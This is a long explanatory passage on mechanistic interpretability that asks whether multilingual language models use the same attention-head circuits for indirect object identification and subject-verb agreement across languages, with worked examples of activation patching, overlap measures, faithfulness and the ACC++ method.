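# Whether language models reuse the same circuit for one task across different languages

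## Circuits and the tasks used to compare languages

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the computations inside the network that produce those probabilities. They often explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, which is the subset of the model's components, and the connections between them, that carries out a given task, such as choosing "has" over "have" after a singular subject. The model may or may not use a circuit found with English sentences for the same task in Spanish or Chinese.

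Earlier research on multilingual models, which learn from text in many languages, has found signs of both shared and language-specific processing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, note that these models transfer skills well between languages, even those with little visible in common, but also develop representations specific to one language. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, likewise cite studies that found neurons tied to a single language. Good performance in two languages therefore doesn't show that a model uses the same mechanism for both. A model that gets verbs right in English and Spanish might use one circuit for both languages or a separate circuit for each.

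It is also risky to guess whether tasks share a circuit from how similar they look. Zhang and colleagues point out that models reuse circuitry for tasks that people would not call the same, and that networks also split up what people see as one category when its surface form varies. Whether languages share a circuit matters in practice because an explanation or intervention worked out in English may carry over to other languages if they do, but Gidi and colleagues warn that it may fail there if they don't.

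### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running total that every component reads from and adds its output to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so components can write in separate directions without interfering with one another's output. Whatever a component adds stays there unless a later one removes it. A signal is content held in one or a few of these directions and passed from one component to another.

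Each layer contains several parallel attention heads followed by an MLP (a feed-forward layer). An attention head moves information from some token positions to others. The head computes a vector called the query at the position where it writes, and a vector called a key at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that key's position and copies from it. Different weights in the head determine where it reads and what it copies, so the two are separable.

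An MLP processes each position separately, so it moves no information between tokens. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each neuron in an MLP as a pattern detector paired with an output vector. The more strongly the neuron activates, the more of that vector it adds to the stream. Attention heads and MLPs therefore have roughly separate roles in grammar. If a verb depends on a subject several words back, an attention head has to bring information about the subject forward, and MLPs can then turn it into a preference for one verb form.

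After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix. The result is one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, the logits are a sum as well, apart from a normalisation step that complicates the arithmetic:

logits = contributions of the attention heads + contributions of the MLPs + contribution of the starting vector

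Researchers can thus measure how much any component adds directly to the score of "has". They mostly track the logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus that of the contrasting wrong answer. When the difference is 0, the two answers are equally probable. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so a difference of 3 makes the right answer about 20 times as probable as the wrong one.

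Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, treat a model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. They define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, they replace the output of everything outside it with an average over sentences that lack the information the task needs. The share of performance that remains is the circuit's faithfulness. The test does not require the circuit to be the smallest one possible. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, say that researchers typically claim only that their collection of components is sufficient.

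### One patching run, step by step

Activation patching replaces a component's output in one run of the model with its output from another run, and measures the effect on the prediction. It usually starts from a minimal pair, two prompts that differ only in the feature under study. For grammatical number, a pair in the style of the English data that Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) used in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* would be "The executive that embarrassed the managers", which calls for "has", and "The executives that embarrassed the managers", which calls for "have". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, break the procedure into three runs:

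1. In the clean run, the model reads the singular prompt, and the experimenter saves the output of every component.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the plural prompt, and the experimenter records the logits.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the plural prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites the output of one component, say one attention head, with the saved output from the clean run. Everything after that head then computes as usual.

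With invented numbers, the results for three different heads might look like this:

| Run | Logit of "has" | Logit of "have" | Logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (singular subject) | 14.0 | 11.0 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Corrupted (plural subject) | 11.5 | 13.5 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, head A patched | 13.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Corrupted, head B patched | 11.6 | 13.5 | −1.9 | 0.02 |
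| Corrupted, head C patched | 11.2 | 13.7 | −2.5 | −0.1 |

The last column rescales the logit difference so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for fully restored performance:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

For head A, this is (1.0 + 2.0) / (3.0 + 2.0) = 0.6. This head's output alone makes the model prefer "has", although the subject in the prompt is still plural. Head B hardly matters. Head C pushes the model away from the right answer, and Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over plain probability partly because such negative components can go undetected when probability is used. The experimenter repeats the third run for every head and averages over many sentence pairs to map which heads matter for grammatical number.

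Patching finds only the components that respond to what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these finds components that process which person is named, but misses any that determine that the answer should be a country. In the agreement example, a component that prepares the model for a verb of any kind would score about 0 however much the model relied on it. The two prompts can also differ only in language. Patching into "The Colosseum is in" from the same statement in Italian would show where the model stores the language, but might miss the components that recall the fact.

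The direction of copying also affects which components are found. The run above copies clean outputs into a corrupted run ("denoising"), which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted outputs into a clean run ("noising") tests whether the component is necessary. If either of two heads alone can do the job, denoising finds both, but noising finds neither because the other head can still do the job. If the job needs both heads, noising finds them and denoising misses them. Two experimenters can therefore get different lists of components from the same model on the same task, so a comparison between languages means little unless the method stays fixed.

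### Following single connections

Patching head A changes the input of every component in later layers, so the recovery of 0.6 combines the effects of all the routes by which the head affects the answer. Path patching lets the change reach only one chosen target. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that only one late MLP receives the clean output of head A, and the logit difference rises from −2.0 to −0.2, a recovery of 0.36. If only the unembedding receives that output, the logit difference rises to −1.8, a recovery of 0.04. The head would then act mainly by supplying information to that MLP, which activation patching alone could not have shown.

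Wang and colleagues, who introduced the technique, run it in the noising direction. They change one head's output, freeze all the other heads at their original values, record the resulting input to the target, and insert that input into a final run. They consider the connection important if the logit difference drops sharply. Because they let MLPs recompute, a "direct" path can pass through an MLP but not through another attention head.

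*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) presents a method of the same name that needs one ordinary run on one prompt. The method works backwards from the final residual stream, scores each incoming vector by how close it is to the sum it helps form, and keeps the connections that score above a threshold. It needs no contrasting prompt, but the result includes heads that are active on almost any text as well as those specific to the task.

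### Indirect object identification

The first of the two main tasks is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and Susan went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues studied it in GPT-2 Small, an English model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Over 100,000 sentences, the model's mean logit difference between the right name and the repeated one was 3.56, and it gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

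Working backwards from the logits, mostly with path patching, they found a circuit of 26 heads whose main line runs as follows:

1. At the second "Susan", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "Susan" and register the repetition. Induction heads do the same job by a longer route: previous-token heads have already copied information about the first "Susan" onto the word after it ("went"), and the induction heads attend to that word.
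2. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) collect this information from the second "Susan" and write it into the queries of the name-mover heads, which turns their attention away from both occurrences of the name.
3. The name-mover heads, also at "to", attend to the name that remains, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The S-inhibition heads pass on a position signal, which marks where the first "Susan" stood, and a token signal, which carries the name. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in the heads' outputs from sentences with the names reordered or replaced. The resulting logit difference was close to 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token, where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and token is 0 when the name is unrelated. GPT-2 Small thus relies on both signals, but more on position.

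Some heads fit this account less well. Negative name-mover heads make the correct name less likely, perhaps to guard against confident mistakes. Backup name-mover heads do little until researchers remove the regular ones, then take over so well that the logit difference drops by only 5%. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance when Wang and colleagues knocked out all other heads. But they found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the account is incomplete. They left the MLPs intact throughout and did not explain their role.

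If the model follows this algorithm and finds the answer by discarding a repeated name, then repeating the other name too should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned the right name a second time, the model rated the wrong name as more likely in 23% of cases. Inserting a sentence with the wrong name had no such effect.

The method also affects which heads a study finds. Zhang and Nanda patched the attention heads of GPT-2 Small one at a time, scored them by logit difference, and found only one of the three name-mover heads. They concluded that finding the whole circuit takes path patching and extensive manual inspection.

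IOI works well for comparing languages because its structure barely changes in translation. Zhang and colleagues translated the names and all fifteen sentence templates into Chinese, and the task was still to find the name that occurs only once.

### Subject–verb agreement

The second task, subject–verb agreement, is useful for the opposite reason: languages differ in how much of it they have. In the present tense of "speak", the forms are:

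| Subject | English | Spanish | Swedish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | speak | hablo | talar | 说 (shuō) |
| you (one person) | speak | hablas | talar | 说 |
| he/she | speaks | habla | talar | 说 |
| we | speak | hablamos | talar | 说 |
| you (several people) | speak | habláis | talar | 说 |
| they | speak | hablan | talar | 说 |

Spanish has a different verb form in every row. English changes the verb only in the third-person singular, and Swedish and Chinese never change it to match the subject. Gidi and colleagues therefore class Spanish as a conjugating language, Swedish and Chinese as non-conjugating, and English as intermediate. Swedish verbs still mark tense ("talar", "talade"), but Chinese verbs have no tense endings, so Chinese can also be contrasted with English in experiments on the past tense, where English uses "walked" and Chinese keeps the bare stem.

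Researchers pose the agreement task in two ways. Ferrando and Costa-jussà use sentences with a singular or plural noun as subject, as in the executive example. Gidi and colleagues use a template that translates easily into many languages, "Conjugation of the verb … in present tense:" followed by a pronoun. The model then supplies the conjugated verb. Spanish speakers often leave the pronoun out because the verb ending identifies the subject, but these prompts always include it, so the model has the same cue in every language.

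Patching can't use a logit difference between right and wrong verb forms when the verb doesn't change with its subject. In Spanish, "yo" takes "hablo" and "tú" takes "hablas", so the two forms can be compared, but the Swedish "jag" and "du" both take "talar", which leaves no wrong form. For such cases, Gidi and colleagues measure whether patching raises the score of the right form alone. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with the Chinese past tense, which has no minimal pairs, so they used information flow routes instead.

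## What it means for two circuits to be the same

Suppose that researchers have found one circuit for subject–verb agreement in English and another in Spanish. If they call the two circuits the same, they could mean any of five things:

| Claim | Meaning | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | The same components matter in both languages | Pearson correlation of importance scores, or Jaccard overlap of the top heads |
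| Roles | These components do the same job in both languages | Comparison of attention patterns |
| Signals | They pass on the same content in the same directions of the residual stream | Cosine between the directions |
| Transfer | A circuit or signal from one language works in the other | Faithfulness |
| Algorithm | Two separately trained models follow the same steps, although their components have no one-to-one match | Comparison of the steps, with no standard number |

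Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. For example, a model can use the same heads for different functions in two languages, and two circuits that share few connections can produce the same behaviour.

### Measuring overlap

Patching gives every attention head an importance score for the task. These are invented scores for a model with five heads:

| Head | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
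|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Language B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two rows rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. We subtract each row's mean (0.24 in both cases) from its scores, multiply the two differences for each head, and add up the products to get 0.342. We then divide by the square root of the product of the two rows' summed squared differences, √(0.452 × 0.372) = 0.410, which gives a correlation of 0.83.

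Jaccard overlap, also called intersection over union, is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It ignores the size of the heads' scores. If the top two heads are 1 and 2 in language A, and 1 and 3 in language B, only head 1 is in both sets, so the overlap is one in three, or 0.33. If the top three heads are 1, 2 and 3 in both languages, the overlap for the top three is 1.

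The same scores can therefore make the two circuits look very similar or mostly different, depending on the measure. The correlation is high because the model relies mainly on head 1 in both languages. But the second-highest-scoring head differs between the languages, so their top-two sets share only one head.

Heads that do nothing in either language also raise the Pearson correlation. Without heads 4 and 5, it would fall to 0.69, and with hundreds more heads that score 0 in both languages, it would rise to about 0.90. Gidi and colleagues still prefer it for comparing agreement circuits. They found that Pearson and cosine similarity gave the most consistent results, while Spearman correlation, which uses only the ranking of the heads, was noisier. Jaccard overlap of the top 20 heads captured some of the pattern but not the differences in size.

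They correlate absolute scores because they want to know where the important heads are, rather than whether those heads favor the right answer. As a result, a head that promotes the right verb form in one language and suppresses it in the other counts as a match. If head 1 scored −0.7 in language B, the absolute scores would still correlate at 0.83, but the signed scores at −0.81.

### Roles and signals

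A head can also push towards the right answer in both languages by different means, for example by attending to the subject pronoun in one and the verb's infinitive in the other. To check for this, Gidi and colleagues take the heads that rank among the top 20 in both languages and compare, across languages, how each head's attention at the last position is divided among the pronoun, the infinitive and the rest of the prompt.

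Dividing a head's attention into three shares gives only a coarse summary of what it does. Suppose that a head gives the pronoun, the infinitive and all other tokens 30%, 5% and 65% of its attention in Spanish, but 15%, 5% and 80% in Swedish. The pronoun gets half as much attention in Swedish, but the cosine similarity between the two profiles is still 0.97, where 1 means identical proportions. A high similarity is therefore convincing evidence that the head does the same job in both languages only if heads with different jobs score clearly lower. Attention patterns also don't show what information a head copies from the tokens it attends to.

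Heads with the same role can pass on different signals. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites Franco and colleagues' finding that a name-mover head in IOI can carry entirely different signals when the prompt template changes, although its broad role stays the same. If this can happen between two English templates, it can presumably happen between two languages.

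To compare signals, researchers first estimate a direction for each language. For grammatical number, they could subtract a head's average output for singular subjects from its average output for plural ones. The cosine between two such directions, u and v, is:

cosine = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0, so a cosine of 0.5 would be far above what chance would produce.

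Cosine similarity ignores length, so a Spanish number signal could point in exactly the same direction as the English one but be too short to change an English verb. A Spanish signal with a cosine of only 0.5 could still have the full effect if it were twice as long as the English one and the component receiving it responded only to the part along the English direction. Researchers therefore have to insert a signal into the model's processing of another language to find out whether it works there.

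### Faithfulness and transfer

Researchers can test whether a whole circuit transfers by measuring its faithfulness on the other task or language:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(all ablated)) / (m(model) − m(all ablated))

Here, m is a measure of performance, such as the logit difference. It is calculated for the model with only the circuit intact, for the model with every component's output replaced ("ablated"), and for the whole model. The formula has the same form as the recovery score for a single patched head. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports a logit difference of 3.80 for GPT-2 Small on IOI, and 0.03 when the prompts were corrupted. A circuit that reached 3.20 would have a faithfulness of (3.20 − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03) = 0.84.

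The score depends on which connections the experimenter keeps. Many studies keep all outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the circuit search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the selected connections, accuracy was up to 85 percentage points lower. A circuit that seems to transfer well when all outgoing connections are kept may therefore partly rely on connections outside it.

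A circuit may also perform worse than the whole model on its own task, so *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) divides a circuit's score on another task by the score of that task's own circuit. If an English circuit has a faithfulness of 0.60 on Spanish prompts and the Spanish circuit has 0.75, the English circuit scores 80% as high as the Spanish one.

### High overlap without transfer

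Hanna and colleagues used this kind of test to check whether overlap is a good guide to shared mechanisms. They studied nine tasks in GPT-2 Small, all in English, and for each task took the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. They then calculated the overlap of every pair of circuits and ran each circuit on the other tasks, again dividing its score on each task by the score of that task's own circuit.

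Two of the tasks involve looking up a property of a word. In Capital–Country, the model completes "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania". In Hypernymy, it completes "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems". The circuits for these tasks had a node overlap of 0.58, meaning that 58% of the attention heads and MLPs found in at least one circuit were in both. The Hypernymy circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on Capital–Country, but the Capital–Country circuit reached only 0.2 on Hypernymy.

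Even the Hypernymy circuit's score of 0.61 on Capital–Country is less impressive than it looks, because faithfulness is measured from the corrupted run, in which the model prefers the wrong country. The logit difference was 6.12 for clean prompts and −6.72 for corrupted ones, so a circuit that left the model undecided between the right and wrong country would score 6.72 / 12.84 = 0.52, before dividing by the score of the task's own circuit. The borrowed circuit therefore left the model with a slight preference for the right country at best. On Hypernymy, an undecided model would score 0.25, so with the Capital–Country circuit the model still leaned towards the wrong category.

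Overlap cannot predict such a result because it is the same in both directions, but transfer may not be. Hanna and colleagues think the Hypernymy circuit did better because it is much larger and so covers more of what other tasks need. They also tried a one-sided measure, the share of one circuit's components that the other contains. This measure reflected the Hypernymy circuit's broader coverage, but it made other pairs of tasks look more similar than their faithfulness scores warranted.

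It also matters which components the circuits share. The connection from the input to the first MLP is often crucial, but an overlap score counts it no more than any other. In the most extreme case, an automated method found an IOI circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the circuit Wang and colleagues had found by hand, but the automated circuit's faithfulness was 0.

Across all pairs of tasks, node overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86. But much of this comes from pairs whose circuits share almost nothing and don't transfer, or share a great deal and do. Between these extremes, overlap doesn't reliably predict transfer. Two variants of a task in which the model has to produce a larger number than one in the prompt had a node overlap of 0.64, close to the 0.58 of the lookup tasks, and their circuits transferred well in both directions. Most comparisons between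 languages are likely to fall in this middle range, so overlap alone can't show whether their circuits are the same.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) notes that a circuit's faithfulness score rises when it includes components that help performance, but not when it includes components that lower it. A circuit can even score higher by leaving out components like the negative name-mover heads in IOI. Hanna and colleagues try to avoid this by selecting connections with high absolute scores, which keeps the harmful ones in. Absolute scores are therefore useful for building a circuit, even though they hide differences in sign when researchers compare two circuits.

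### A floor and a ceiling for overlap

An overlap of 0.5 between English and Spanish means nothing until one knows what to expect from unrelated circuits and from identical ones.

The lowest baseline is chance. Two sets of 20 heads drawn at random from GPT-2 Small's 144 would share about three on average, a Jaccard overlap of 0.07. Hanna and colleagues calculate how likely random selection is to produce an overlap at least as large as the one observed. This test is easy to pass because some components matter for almost any text. Even their least similar tasks had a node overlap of about 0.25.

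A comparison between languages needs an unrelated control task, because circuits for different tasks can also overlap. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits from five models for six tasks, including indirect object identification (IOI), addition and science questions. Each circuit consisted of the attention heads and MLPs that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. With one common automated method, the circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Circuits found by two different methods for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23.

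The shared components were important but not specific to a task. With the first method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. A high overlap between English and Spanish circuits that include MLPs might therefore mostly reflect components that the model uses for every task.

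Comparing individual MLP neurons instead of whole components makes it easier to distinguish the circuits for unrelated tasks. These neuron circuits hardly overlapped, and removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's circuit. But the neurons that mattered also varied between examples of the same task. In the median case, only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a single example belonged to the circuit for the task as a whole. Because of this variation, two languages would look different at the neuron level even if the model processed them the same way.

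Measuring overlap requires a noise ceiling, which is the overlap between circuits found for the same task in the same language from different samples of sentences. Circuits from two different languages can't be expected to overlap much more than this. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that researchers should treat any circuit as an estimate from limited data. They draw 100 new datasets at random from the original examples, repeat the whole search on each, and calculate the average overlap between the resulting circuits. Small changes in the data or settings produced very different circuits on tasks including subject–verb agreement and indirect object identification (IOI). A connection's importance varies a lot from sentence to sentence, so its average differs between samples, and a small difference can move the connection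 across the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit.

Suppose that the agreement circuits found from two samples of English sentences overlap by 0.60 (the ceiling), while the circuits for English agreement and English addition overlap by 0.40 (the floor). An overlap of 0.55 between the English and Spanish agreement circuits is then three-quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling. If the floor were 0.10 and the ceiling 0.95, the same overlap would suggest that the two languages' circuits differ considerably.

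Translating a prompt changes its wording as well as its language. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that rephrasing the same input can produce a substantially different circuit. The overlap between two English templates may therefore be a fairer ceiling for comparing English and Spanish than the overlap between two samples from one template, which is likely to be higher.

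### Low overlap without different mechanisms

The work of Bayat Makou and colleagues shows what can go wrong without a ceiling. They tested five English-trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a simple copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word and ten more words, then the first five again, and has to continue with the target. The task is the same whether the words are common or rare, so the researchers searched for the circuit separately at four levels of word frequency, three times per level.

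In the largest model, circuits for different word-frequency levels had an average overlap of 0.37, while circuits from repeated searches at the same level had an overlap of 0.39. The difference was statistically reliable but tiny compared with the variation between searches. The low overlap across levels is therefore not enough to show that the model handles rare and common words very differently.

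The circuits were also nearly interchangeable. Connections found at only one frequency level improved performance at the other levels 81–97% as much as at their own, depending on the model. In another test, the researchers copied the residual stream at the final position from a run with words of one frequency into a run with words of another. In all but the smallest model, the output then followed the copied content at least 94% of the time, and copying between runs at the same frequency level gave almost the same result.

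Bayat Makou and colleagues explain this by redundancy. If a model has several routes that can each do the same job, a search that removes connections one by one has to keep some routes and drop others, and slight differences in the input can change which ones it keeps. Low overlap between circuits can therefore come from the search rather than from the model.

This argument would be weak if the tests couldn't detect a real difference. To check, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used attention heads for copying and MLPs for recall. In these models, circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches under the same rule, and the connections specific to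 one rule did not help with the other.

They also repeated the main comparison on English subject–verb agreement, with prompts that put a noun of the opposite number between the subject and "is" or "are". In the largest model, the overlap was 0.54 between frequency levels and 0.59 within them, and the connections found at only one level again transferred almost fully. Low overlap between English and Spanish circuits would therefore not prove that the model uses two mechanisms. These results don't imply that the two circuits are interchangeable, though, because changing word frequency is a much smaller change than changing the language.

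### Comparing separately trained models

All these overlap measures assume that head 1 in one circuit is the same head as head 1 in the other. This is true when one multilingual model reads both languages, but not when an English model and a Chinese model are trained separately. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, because a model computes the same function if two heads in a layer swap all their weights. In the five-head example, swapping heads 1 and 5 in language B alone would change the correlation from 0.83 to −0.53 without changing what the model does. Gidi and colleagues therefore calculate similarity only within each model, then average the results across models.

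Researchers can compare models by algorithm rather than by individual head. For IOI, they would look in each model for heads that detect the repeated name, heads that turn attention away from it, and heads that copy the other name, then use patching to check that each group feeds the next. The number of heads and the layers they are in may differ between models. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a precedent from Tigges and colleagues, who found that in English-trained models the IOI algorithm stayed stable across model sizes and during training, while the individual heads that carried it out changed.

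Whether two circuits count as the same depends heavily on how detailed their descriptions are. "Find the repeated name and output the other one" would fit almost any model that gets the answer right. A more detailed description is more informative but may not be the only one that fits. Bayat Makou and colleagues recount an exhaustive search of very small networks trained on logical functions, which found several different algorithms that all passed the usual tests for the same network.

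## Indirect object identification: the same attention heads, partly different signals

Zhang and colleagues tested whether BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model with 24 layers of 16 heads each, uses the same attention heads for indirect object identification (IOI) in English and Chinese. They found that it mostly does, but they did not check whether those heads pass on the same signals.

### English and Chinese in BLOOM

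ChatGPT translated the names and the fifteen templates, and native speakers checked the translations. Each name is a single token, so the model gives its whole answer in one prediction. BLOOM gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in 100% of the English prompts and 95% of the Chinese ones. The right name was also the most probable of all tokens in 96% of the English prompts and 93% of the Chinese ones. BLOOM therefore does the task well enough in both languages to make comparing its circuits meaningful.

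To find the important heads, Zhang and colleagues applied the information flow routes method to 50 prompts in each language. They counted a head as active on a prompt if its contribution to the residual stream exceeded 0.03, then calculated how often each head was active in each language. Across all heads, the English and Chinese frequencies had a Pearson correlation of 0.72.

As a control, they compared English IOI with an English past-tense task, in which the model must continue a prompt like "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" with "walked". The correlation between these two tasks was only 0.48. If the heads the model uses depended mainly on the language, English IOI should have resembled the other English task more than it resembled Chinese IOI. The control is fairly strict, because heads that are active on any English text raise the correlation between the two English tasks but not the one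 between English and Chinese.

Still, 0.48 is high for two tasks with such different answers. One likely reason is that information flow routes also pick up heads that are active on almost any text. Zhang and colleagues noticed that many of the heads shared by the two English tasks were also active in Chinese IOI. They suspected, but did not test, that these heads matter for a wide range of tasks. Another possible reason is that heads that copy earlier words could be useful in both tasks, since the past-tense prompts require the model to retrieve a verb from the previous sentence. In either case, much of the 0.72 correlation probably comes from heads that aren't specific to IOI.

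It is harder to say how close 0.72 is to a perfect match, because Zhang and colleagues do not report the correlation between two samples of English IOI prompts, which would serve as a ceiling. If that ceiling were 0.95, the English–Chinese correlation would be about halfway from the control to the ceiling: (0.72 − 0.48) / (0.95 − 0.48) = 0.51. If it were 0.80, the correlation would be three-quarters of the way.

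These frequencies also don't show what the heads do, so Zhang and colleagues traced the circuit in each language with path patching. They worked backwards from the logits, as Wang and colleagues had done in GPT-2 Small, and then tested the role of each head. For some roles, they checked whether a head had the expected attention pattern on repeated sequences of random tokens.

Most of the heads and their roles were the same in English and Chinese. Together, the two circuits have three duplicate-token heads, in layers 0, 7 and 11, and eleven name-mover heads, in layers 18 to 21. They also have previous-token, induction, S-inhibition and negative name-mover heads. The same procedure identified heads for all six roles in a second multilingual model, Qwen2-0.5B-instruct. Zhang and colleagues also found a similar algorithm in separately trained English and Chinese models.

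This is good evidence that BLOOM's English and Chinese circuits overlap and that the shared heads play the same roles. It is weaker evidence that the circuits are interchangeable, because Zhang and colleagues report no faithfulness scores and did not report testing the English circuit on Chinese prompts. The model may also treat the two languages differently. When the two names swapped places, the model's top answer was the right name less often in English (91% of prompts, down from 96%) but more often in Chinese (99.5%, up from 93%). The same heads could produce this difference if they received different signals, or signals of different strength, in the two languages.

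### Tracing the signals that direct a head's attention

Averaging over many prompts to find a circuit can hide differences between those prompts. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) argues that most earlier studies assumed a single stable mechanism for each task, and that circuits actually vary from prompt to prompt. A revised version, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), describes ACC++, which traces a separate circuit for each prompt (ACC stands for "attention-causal communication"). The method needs only one ordinary run of the model and no corrupted prompt, so researchers don't have to construct minimal pairs in every language.

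ACC++ explains why a head attends where it does. Suppose that a name-mover head at the final word, "to", attends strongly to "Mary". Before the softmax, the head's score for this pair of positions is:

score = xᵀ Ω y

Here, x is the residual stream at "to", y is the residual stream at "Mary", and Ω is the product of the head's query and key weights. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits Ω into pairs of directions, uₖ and vₖ, each with a strength σₖ. The score then becomes a sum with one term for each pair:

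score = Σₖ σₖ (x · uₖ)(y · vₖ)

A term is large when the stream at "to" has a lot of content along uₖ and the stream at "Mary" has a lot along the matching vₖ. If the two amounts are 2 and 1.5 and the strength is 1, this pair of directions adds 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3 to the score. A head in GPT-2 Small has 64 such pairs, while the residual stream has 768 dimensions. Most of what the stream contains therefore has no effect on where a given head attends.

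The rest of the method works as follows:

1. ACC++ measures how much the starting vector at "to" and each earlier head and MLP contributed along each direction uₖ. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
2. It estimates how much each candidate contributes to the share of attention that "Mary" receives, using a technique called integrated gradients, which averages the candidate's effect as all the scores grow from zero to their actual values.
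3. It removes the candidates one at a time, starting with the highest estimate, until the attention to "Mary" falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that caused the head to attend there.
4. It does the same on the other side, with what earlier components wrote along the directions vₖ at "Mary" and the other available tokens.
5. If a signal came from another attention head, ACC++ repeats the procedure for that head, and continues until no heads are left to explain.

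The trace begins with the heads that directly affect the score of the right answer. The attention threshold depends on how many tokens the head can attend to. In the English IOI experiments, it was 2.5 divided by that number, or 2.5 times what each token would get if attention were spread evenly.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the head can attend to ten tokens and the threshold is therefore 0.25:

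| Candidate signal | Added to the score of "Mary" | Added to the score of each other token |
|---|---|---|
| Head A, direction 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| MLP B, direction 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Head C, direction 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| MLP D, direction 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 7.0 | 3.0 |

After the softmax, "Mary" receives 0.86 of the attention. MLP D contributes the most to the score of "Mary", but it raises every other score by the same amount, so removing it would not change the attention. Removing the signal from head A lowers the attention on "Mary" to 0.33, and also removing the signal from MLP B lowers it to 0.15, which is below the threshold. ACC++ would therefore keep these two signals and discard the others.

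The previous version of the method, ACC, scored candidates before the softmax and chose components and directions separately. Its circuits for IOI prompts in GPT-2 Small averaged 205 nodes and 639 connections, compared with 85 and 154 for ACC++. To check that the signals affect the answer as well as attention, Franco and colleagues removed some of them from the residual stream. The model's performance on IOI changed considerably, although the stream barely changed (its cosine similarity to the original was close to 0.99). Removing random signals had much weaker effects.

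ACC++ explains where a head attends, but not how the information the head copies from there affects the answer. If an MLP wrote one of the signals, ACC++ also doesn't identify which earlier components caused the MLP to write it.

### Name order changes the circuit within English

The variation among IOI circuits within English is a useful baseline for comparing languages. Franco and colleagues traced circuits for English prompts in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Google's Gemma-2 2B. They used 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of fifteen templates and two name orders. The answer is the first name in one order ("While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to") and the second name in the other ("Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to").

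They treated each circuit as a set of connections, each labelled with the direction it uses, so two circuits that used the same connection but different directions would not match on it. They defined the distance between two circuits as 1 minus their Jaccard overlap, and a clustering algorithm then repeatedly merged the closest groups.

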